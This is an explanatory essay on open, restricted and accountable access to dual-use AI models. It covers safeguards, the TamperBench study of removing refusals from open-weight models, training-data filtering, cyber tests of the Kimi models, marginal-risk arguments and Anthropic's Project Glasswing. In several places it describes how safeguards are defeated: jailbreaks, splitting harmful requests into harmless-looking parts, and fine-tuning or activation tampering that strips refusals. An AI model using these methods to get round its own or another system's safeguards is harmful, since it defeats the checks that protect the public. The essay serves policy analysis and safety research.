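# Access to dual-use AI capabilities: open, restricted and accountable models

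## What is a dual-use AI capability, and what are the three ways to share one?

A dual-use AI capability is something an AI model can do that helps both legitimate and malicious users. Most examples come from computer security and biology. A model that finds flaws in software can help people repair the software or break into it. A model that can predict how a genetic change affects the shell of a harmless virus is useful for gene therapy, but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Somebody therefore has to decide who gets such a capability and on what terms.

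There are three main ways to share a dual-use AI capability. Under open access, the developer publishes the model and anyone can download it. Under restricted access, only organisations that the developer or a government has picked may use it. Under accountable access, anyone who meets stated conditions may use the model, but the provider knows who they are, monitors what they do and can revoke their access.

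### One request, two purposes

The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), shows why the decision is hard. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, such as handing over a file of passwords. An engineer who wants to patch the flaw needs to know where it is in the code, what input triggers it and what happens then. An attacker needs the same facts, so the correct answer is the same for both, and the harm or benefit depends on what the asker does next. The word "my" is little evidence of ownership, since anyone can claim somebody else's code as their own.

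*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives a similar example from biology. A vaccine designer might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise, but so might someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A provider that sees only the text of a request will sometimes refuse legitimate users (over-refusal) and sometimes help malicious ones (under-refusal). Stricter filtering reduces under-refusal but increases over-refusal. Attackers can also split an obviously harmful request into ordinary-looking questions that a filter would let through individually.

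Asking users to explain themselves is not enough, because an attacker can also claim to be a security researcher. Wybitul therefore proposes verification, which means checking who users are, whom they work for and whether their purpose is legitimate. This relies on evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity document, an employer or a professional certificate.

### How a provider controls a model

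How much control a provider has depends mostly on where the model runs. A trained model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine its answers. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and computers powerful enough to run them can use and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that releasing such a model is irreversible, because a hosting site can take down the files but cannot delete the copies people have already made.

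With most commercial models, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's. Users send requests there through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Since every request and answer passes through the provider's systems, the provider can make users log in, limit how much they use the model and close their accounts. It can also store requests and answers for a while to find misuse later, a practice called data retention. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced a 30-day retention rule for its most capable class of models in June 2026.

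Providers also build safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. One of these is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples and human ratings until it declines requests such as those for help stealing passwords. The resulting behaviour is stored in the model's weights. Refusal training is far from foolproof, because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get round it. One public contest gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

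A classifier is a separate automated system that checks the requests sent to a model and the model's answers, and flags or blocks some of them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set up classifiers that passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

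Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It has many ordinary uses, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to drafting legal documents. But it changes the weights that hold the refusal training, so it can also undo that training. Anyone who has downloaded a model can do this without permission. Classifiers offer no protection unless the person running the model chooses to use one.

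### Four tests

The three approaches differ in who can get access, whether the provider knows who the user is, whether it can observe the use, and whether it can withdraw access later. The table also has a row for general availability, which is how most people who use AI get access to it. Any customer may use the model on the developer's servers, and safeguards block high-risk requests.

| Approach | Who can get in? | Does the provider know the user? | Can it observe the use? | Can it withdraw access? |
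|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Anyone able to run the model | No | No, if the model runs on the user's own hardware | No |
| General availability | Any customer | Partly, through an account and payment details | Yes | Yes, though a banned user may return under another name |
| Accountable access | Anyone who meets stated conditions | Yes, after verification | Yes | Yes |
| Restricted access | Organisations that the developer or a government picks | Yes | Usually | Usually |

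Some developers make people register before they download a model, but this moves open access only slightly closer to the other two ways of sharing. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, notes that a recipient can send the weights to somebody else, and the developer has no full view of who is sharing what. Registration identifies whoever took the first copy, but the developer can't see what happens on that person's computer or take the copy back.

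Restricted and accountable access differ mainly in how users get access. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic, which was giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, with OpenAI, which was opening its tools to a wider group of users who passed its checks. Under restricted access, a competent security team that hasn't been selected can't get in, whatever it could prove about itself. Under accountable access, the conditions are public and the team can apply. The provider still has some discretion in judging the application, but the applicant knows what evidence to provide.

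General availability is the lowest tier of accountable access. A tier is a level of access with its own permitted uses, entry conditions and security rules. At this tier, the provider asks for little identification and in return keeps its safeguards at full strength, which still allows much defensive work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide to its scheme for security professionals, says users do not need special approval to review code or patch known flaws. Users whose work is blocked by the safeguards can apply for a higher tier. They must then prove their identity, usually agree to data retention, and accept that Anthropic may narrow or withdraw their access. Some customers are exempt from retention, so even here the answer to the third question is not always a simple yes.

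The table leaves out diversion, which is when an approved user gives an unapproved person access to the model or its output. For example, the user may lend a colleague a password or hand over a working attack that the model wrote. Verification makes diversion easier to trace but does not prevent it.

The table also doesn't show what an attacker could do without the model. Marginal risk is the extra harm a release causes beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that can do no more than a free, widely used hacking tool has a low marginal risk, even if its capability sounds alarming. One weakness of this measure, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together raise the total a great deal.

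Limits on a closed model do little to delay access to a capability if a downloadable, open-weight model gains it soon afterwards. The time between a capability appearing in a closed model and in an open-weight one is called the open-weight lag. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

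### Where the idea came from

The debate began with the narrower question of what AI researchers should publish. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. It used the time between releases to study possible harms, but it could not take back a model once it had released it.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argued that developers could never get enough control just by deciding what to publish. A model is a file that people can inspect and copy, but it is also a tool that people can use without having the file. Under structured access, the developer lets people use the tool but withholds whatever they would need to rebuild or change it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard, which lets its holder into certain rooms of a building.

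Shevlane argues that withholding part of the information works badly for a dual-use technology, because any amount that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. The release was unusable on its own, but anyone who found substitute code online had full use of the model. Published information also spreads from person to person, and its author cannot revoke it if the consequences are worse than expected.

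Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be part of the software or a matter of procedure. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could strip medical texts from the training data, or could vet users and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building a version without them. Shevlane considered ways of protecting models that run on a user's own machine, including encrypted weights, but thought they would be hard to make work and preferred to keep models in the cloud. There the developer can monitor use, change the rules and offer different tiers of access to different kinds of people, an arrangement close to what is now called accountable access.

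The early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI approved users and reviewed outside companies' proposed applications. It was wary of open-ended chatbots, though one confined to mathematics questions would probably have passed. In late 2022, it launched ChatGPT, an open-ended chatbot. A provider can loosen its rules and tighten them again later, but it gives up that option when it publishes the weights.

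An obvious objection to structured access is that it gives the developer a great deal of power. Shevlane accepted that developers might choose badly or for commercial reasons, and proposed that governments or independent bodies could set the terms. Shevlane also doubted that publishing a model distributes power in the way supporters of publication hope, because each user can use the model as they like but has no say in how anyone else uses it. This reply is good but incomplete, because it depends on outside oversight that structured access does not itself provide.

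Solaiman then set out the options between secrecy and full publication as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through an application, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. A fully open release includes the training data and code as well as the weights. The more open a system is, the more thoroughly outsiders can study it and the harder it is for the developer to control misuse. Solaiman treats the choice of users separately, since a developer can screen people at several of these levels. This distinction is useful because the gradient mostly describes how much of a system the developer releases, while restricted and accountable access concern who may use the parts the developer keeps.

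Many people may be unable to use even a published model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates making a model available from making it accessible, which depends on whether people have the computers to run it, the skill and software to operate it, and a use for what it produces. In early 2025, running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on your own premises took at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, while a small model derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Renting computers lowers the entry cost, and a simple chat window lowers the skill required. Both help attackers as well as defenders, so the fact that anyone can download a model is weak evidence of how many of either will use it.

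### Mixed approaches

Developers rarely stick to one approach. OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025 and kept its stronger ones on its servers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on evidence of safety. The promote, manage and deny framework sorts capabilities by how widely to share them.

A single model is often shared in more than one way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. Ordinary customers get Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while vetted organisations can get Mythos.

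OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses to the same prompt differ by access level. The prompt asks for working attack code against a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. At the default level, the user gets a warning, or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. A verified defender who sends the same prompt to GPT-5.5 gets the attack code and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

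## What does open release make possible, and what can no longer be undone?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model in private, adapt it, study how it works, and remove its refusals. The developer can no longer log what people do with the model, fix faults in every copy, or revoke anyone's access.

### What people can do with the weights

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's downloadable weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, Forkast reports, so they fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running a model of that size takes expensive hardware, but anyone who has the hardware can run the model offline, without their requests reaching Moonshot. A hospital could use it on patient records without sending them to anyone, and an attacker could keep their requests private in the same way.

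Developers also adapt open models. By August 2025 they had shared more than 38,000 variants of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Researchers with the weights can record the calculations inside a model, alter one part and see how the answers change. They can also look for hidden faults, such as a tendency to write code with backdoors, or secret ways in. With a hosted model, outsiders usually see only the inputs and outputs, and the provider may change or retire the model before anyone can repeat an experiment.

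Licences do little to limit any of this. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence allows use, modification and distribution. Its conditions are commercial. Some businesses that host the model for others need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products above a certain size must carry its branding. Stricter terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations of Chinese military use.

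### What the developer gives up

If someone finds a flaw in a hosted model's safeguards, the provider can fix it for every user at once. A company that has published the weights can release a fixed version, but the old one keeps working, and a malicious user has no reason to switch.

Companies that host open models keep some control over their use. People who lack the hardware to run a model can use it through a host, which can keep logs and close accounts. But a user banned by one host can move to another, or rent servers and install the model there.

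Developers who release a model openly also make an irreversible decision when they know least about the model. People may later discover a capability that testing missed, or build tools that make a known capability more dangerous. AI Frontiers, which argues for open release of even the most capable models, accepts that it may then be impossible to withdraw them.

### How much protection survives tampering

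Further training can easily undo refusals because refusal training leaves most of what the model learned before in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. Some attacks work without further training, by interfering with the model's internal activity while it runs.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection remains after tampering. They tampered with each of 21 open-weight models in nine ways, searching for the most damaging settings each time. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. They then scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its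 original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, which ruled out attacks that simply wreck a model.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences, the worst scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size didn't protect a model with 70 billion parameters, which reached 0.93 in a smaller trial. Two of the nine kinds of tampering used harmless training data, and even these weakened the refusals. A high score means that a model complies in convincing detail, but its instructions may not work.

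Some of the models came with defences designed to survive tampering, and Hossain and colleagues added others. Most made little difference. One defence lowered a model's worst score by 0.12, but also cut its accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18%, partly because the model stopped giving answers in the requested format. Another reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attack, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. Against a full-strength attack, the same group of defences left every score at 0.82 or higher. A defence of this kind may keep a user from damaging a model's refusals by accident, but it won't stop someone who intends to remove them.

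An attacker may not need to remove an open model's safeguards to use it for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, or from attacking a simulated network.

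### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Because users can easily remove refusals from an open model, the main protection that remains after release is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge. The developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it and later users have nothing to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering knowledge related to biological threats out of training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A first filter caught documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. In one version, a classifier then checked some of these documents and restored the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped that step and removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power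 used for training, and the filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. The models still resisted relearning it, whereas attackers had undone earlier protections within several hundred steps. Training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid another defence, which disrupts how an already trained model processes dangerous topics.

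This is the best evidence that any protection survives publication, but it has limits. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is well within a small company's means. The test questions measured factual knowledge in fairly small models, and someone planning an attack also needs practical skill. Filtering also failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, because a filtered model could use it about as readily as an ordinary one. Adding the scrambling defence helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied passages when both were used together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model, so the model adds less in such cases. That is less reassuring for a task that requires combining hundreds of papers than for one that depends on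 a single fact.

In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* raised a more basic objection, disputing that the missing data caused the resistance. Two models can contain the same information and still differ in how quickly further training changes their answers, because that speed also depends on how their weights encode their behavior. By changing this encoding, the researchers gave the unfiltered model the same apparent resistance as the filtered one, using little compute. If they are right, counting the training steps a model withstands is a poor way to establish that it lacks dangerous knowledge. Filtering could still keep a model from learning that knowledge, but a developer could no longer promise that restoring it would be slow.

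### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built by training Kimi K3 much further. It opened the model to users of its own service in October 2026 and published the weights in November.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) recounts from Moonshot's announcement that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during that extra training. Moonshot traced the rise to writing about security in the general data it used midway through training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

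It then measured the effect on an in-house test built from recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It passed if, within three attempts, it made the program run code of the attacker's choosing with the usual protections switched on. The table compares the results, which are reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

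| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The fall from 90.5% to 81% is unusually informative because it compares two versions of the same model. Without the cuts, the extra training would have added 57 points to Kimi K3's score. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. This doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker with a list of targets can move on to the next one when an attempt fails.

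The effect was probably small because hacking overlaps so much with programming. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does with strange input, and keep testing until something works. Debugging takes the same skills, and Moonshot kept the training that builds them. Dangerous biology depends more on particular facts, which appear in documents that a filter can recognise. Excluding data therefore seems to work better against specialised knowledge than against a skill that draws on a useful general one. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, so excluding data could not remove what that model had already learned.

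In December, AISI tested the published model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into and take over step by step. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June to vetted users only. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one small network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest network. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, but enough to show that their abilities are similar.

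Kimi refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not have to remove any safeguards. Each successful attack cost about $42. The simulated networks had no human defenders, so it remains unclear whether either model could break into a well-defended company. But the results do show that, despite Moonshot's exclusions, the open model was at least as capable as one that Anthropic had thought too risky for general use.

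### The case for openness

Supporters of open release can accept all of this and still think publication is worth the risk, partly because it makes research possible. Hossain and colleagues could measure how fragile refusals are only because they had 21 sets of weights to alter. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could examine the effects of filtering. Without open models, outsiders would have to rely on the developer for much of this work or ask its permission.

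Open release also lets users keep sensitive information private. A closed provider can promise not to look at a law firm's documents, but the firm has to take this on trust. If the firm runs an open model itself, the documents never leave its computers. The same goes for a security team that would rather not tell an outside company about an unpatched flaw in its own systems.

Open models also reach defenders whom no company would vet. Moonshot gives the example of teams that check old code that rarely gets a security review. Other examples might be a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program and has no employer to vouch for them, or a hospital technician in a country the provider does not serve. People can also be shut out because of their nationality alone. Martin reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export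 controls. A foreign defender who lost access in June could download a model of similar strength in November, but so could a foreign attacker, and nobody knows how the number of defenders compares with the number of attackers.

The broadest argument for open release is that it limits the power of the companies that control access to AI. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies come to depend on AI but must rent it from a handful of companies. Such a company can raise its prices, change its rules or cut off a customer, but it has less room to do so when users can download an alternative. This check weakens unless someone keeps paying to train new open models. AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps only firms with other profitable businesses can afford to give such models away, and that they may not do so for long. Users can keep the old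 weights, but those will fall behind newer models.

AI Frontiers would therefore permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of serious harm. It notes that others can also reduce the danger, such as software companies that patch flaws and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons. When the essay appeared in August 2025, it could say that the best models gave malicious users only a negligible advantage. That claim is now much weaker for hacking, because an open model can take over a small simulated network from start to finish for the price of a restaurant meal. It is still reasonable to require strong evidence before restricting models, but there is now more evidence to consider.

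### When the marginal-risk argument works

Developers who publish strong models often argue that the marginal risk is low because attackers already have equally good tools. The argument is sound when an equally capable model is already available to download. Withholding a second one then doesn't reduce what attackers can do, and it gives everyone else fewer models to choose from.

The argument that an open release adds little risk because attackers already have an equivalent model fails for the first open model at a new level of capability. On Moonshot's own test, an open model from DeepSeek already did slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the release added little for someone who wanted to exploit a known flaw. But on AISI's simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long series of steps, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5. The size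 of the marginal risk thus depends on the test used, and the developer usually chooses the test.

The earlier Kimi K3 was less troubling. UK AISI and CAISI compared it with GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a public exploit-writing test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. This was a real advance, but in the exploit test Kimi K3 never gained full control over what the program runs. That was the most serious outcome, and the leading American models achieved it on about half the tasks.

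Some developers measure marginal risk against closed models instead. Moonshot justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by saying that it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hacking puzzles and tasks related to biological threats, to find out what a determined attacker could turn it into. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

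Testing an altered model is much better than testing only the version the developer intends to publish. But a closed model is the wrong baseline for marginal risk, because an attacker who uses one has to get past its classifiers, leaves a record and can lose the account. A slightly less capable open model with none of those obstacles may be more useful to them. The comparison does help if the closed model poses little danger even with its safeguards off, since a weaker open model should then pose little danger too. OpenAI could use that reasoning in 2025, but Moonshot could not in late 2026, when developers had restricted the closed models it trailed because of what those models could do.

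A weaker form of the argument is that somebody else will soon publish an equal model anyway. Because the open-weight lag is only a few months, this is often true. The marginal risk is then the harm done in the months between one release and the next, which may be small for a slow-moving danger and large if defenders need those months to patch their software. But every developer can make the same prediction about the others, and once one of them releases a model on that basis, the next release looks harmless by comparison.

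### US policy since 2024

The US government considered these arguments in 2024, after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 asked for advice on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, responded that July with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

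The advice suited the models of 2024, none of which could do what Kimi K3.1 Pro can. It also had a built-in difficulty, because monitoring is useful if the government can act on the findings, and acting after publication can affect only the next model. To restrict a dangerous release, officials would have to see the evidence before the weights were published.

President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan favoured openness more strongly than the NTIA had. It called on the government to encourage open models and treated the decision to publish as the developer's. By contrast, AI Frontiers describes bipartisan proposals in Congress that would have allowed open release of advanced models only if they were low-risk, and would have made it a crime to upload or even download the others.

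CAISI, which is in the same department as the NTIA, continues part of what the NTIA recommended. It tests both foreign and American open models, and its assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI is the sort of evidence the NTIA had in mind. But Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, is Chinese, so the US government had no direct say over whether it published the model. Washington has instead put pressure on what goes into such models. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, Constantin reports. According to The Decoder, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also accused it of distillation, by training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Anthropic's Fable model. If that is true, a closed model's answers can help build an open rival, and the closed model's provider has to monitor for this as well as for direct misuse.

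### Releasing weights in stages

In a staged release, a developer tries to learn more about a model before taking a step that nobody can reverse. OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 before larger ones. A developer can also offer a model on its own servers first and publish the weights later if it finds nothing alarming.

Moonshot has in effect done this twice, though very quickly. It opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released findings they called preliminary on 23 July, and could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gap between launch and the deadline for the weights was again less than two weeks. AISI published its comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on 8 December, about a month after the weights became available to download. For outside testing to influence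 the decision to release the weights, the hosted stage has to last longer than the tests.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes evidence-based tiers, for which government institutes would set the risk thresholds and publish testing methods. One template for this is the safety case, in which a developer sets out precise claims about a system's safety, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. For open weights, the evidence would have to cover what people could modify the model to do, so a developer would need to attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Even then, the developer could test only the methods of attack that exist at the time.

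Delay also harms independent researchers and small security teams, who go without the model while customers of closed models get further ahead. AI Frontiers objects that a permanent gap between open and closed models would leave everyone reliant on a few companies for the best technology. It adds that liability and licensing rules tend to suit closed developers, who keep control of their models and can show a regulator how people use them. It would accept a lighter requirement that developers get an outside evaluation before publishing a model, share the results with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and write down their reasons for going ahead. This would have given AISI an earlier look at Kimi K3.1 Pro, but would not by itself have stopped the release.

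Any of these schemes also depends on other developers following it. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. The same month, DeepSeek released an updated version of its open R1 model, which later outperformed Opus 4 on combined benchmarks of general ability. As *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges, those benchmarks did not measure the danger that had worried Anthropic. No common standard required DeepSeek to measure it before release.

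## What does restricting a model to a few chosen organisations achieve, and for how long?

Restricting a powerful model to a few organisations gives them time to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have a model that is equally good at finding them. This head start ends once anyone can get an equivalent model, which in 2026 took months. Its value depends on how many flaws people repair in that time. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Mythos models.

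### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use of it, and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

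Mythos Preview's early finds help explain why Anthropic held it back. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. It combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. Each program's maintainers had patched all these flaws by the time Anthropic described them.

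Partners mostly used the model to look for flaws in their own code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that after a month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws of high or critical severity, and all the partners together had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model.

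On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the new group covered industries with few members in the first round, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. In October, Anthropic moved the partners into one tier of its wider programme for verified security professionals.

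### From discovery to repair

Outsiders cannot check how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners found have been fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and patch flaws in their own products without telling anyone. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but noted that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and called Anthropic's refusal to release details "a big problem".

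The open-source part of the work is easier to follow because Anthropic publishes running totals. It used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The models first produce candidates, which are suspected flaws. Outside security firms try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it.

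The table shows how many flaws had reached each stage in May and in November. The May figures come from Anthropic's update, The Hacker News (2026) and a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
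| Confirmed as real by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number still unpatched grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Many confirmed flaws had not yet been reported to maintainers, as Anthropic had passed on only 1,862 of the 6,009 that reviewers had confirmed. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report.

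In May, Anthropic gave several reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder of a flaw publishes it, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Others were overloaded, and a few asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Flaws of high or critical severity took two weeks to patch on average.

The 12% figure for November probably understates the share of these flaws that maintainers will eventually fix, because many of the reports were new. In early September, Anthropic's public ledger of findings listed 2,096 flaws as reported but not fixed. Two months later it listed 4,866, so maintainers had had little time to fix more than half of them.

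*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, draws a harsher conclusion, counting only 217 fixed flaws and only 15 new fixes since September. Cornelißen attributes the difference to how fixes are counted. The ledger marks 217 entries as "fixed", whereas the total of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never replied to Anthropic. An earlier VulnCheck analysis, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), quotes 421 patched flaws from the same dashboard in September. On that measure, maintainers fixed about 200 more flaws in two months, so repair had not stalled, but seven out of eight reported flaws still had no patch.

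VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but some of its other criticisms are stronger. Anthropic gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed as real. That rate covers only 17% of all candidates, and it includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The partners' total of 10,000 may also be too high if it relied on the model's own ratings.

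False alarms take time from the people who write patches. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six described minor ones. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. They get findings faster, but they also have to do the checking that outside firms would otherwise do.

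Organisations that own their code and employ people to fix it have patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests patches. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers patched 629 in about seven months, even though a stronger model found the flaws for them. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity and difficulty, but the comparison suggests that having people available to fix flaws helps much more than having a better model to find them.

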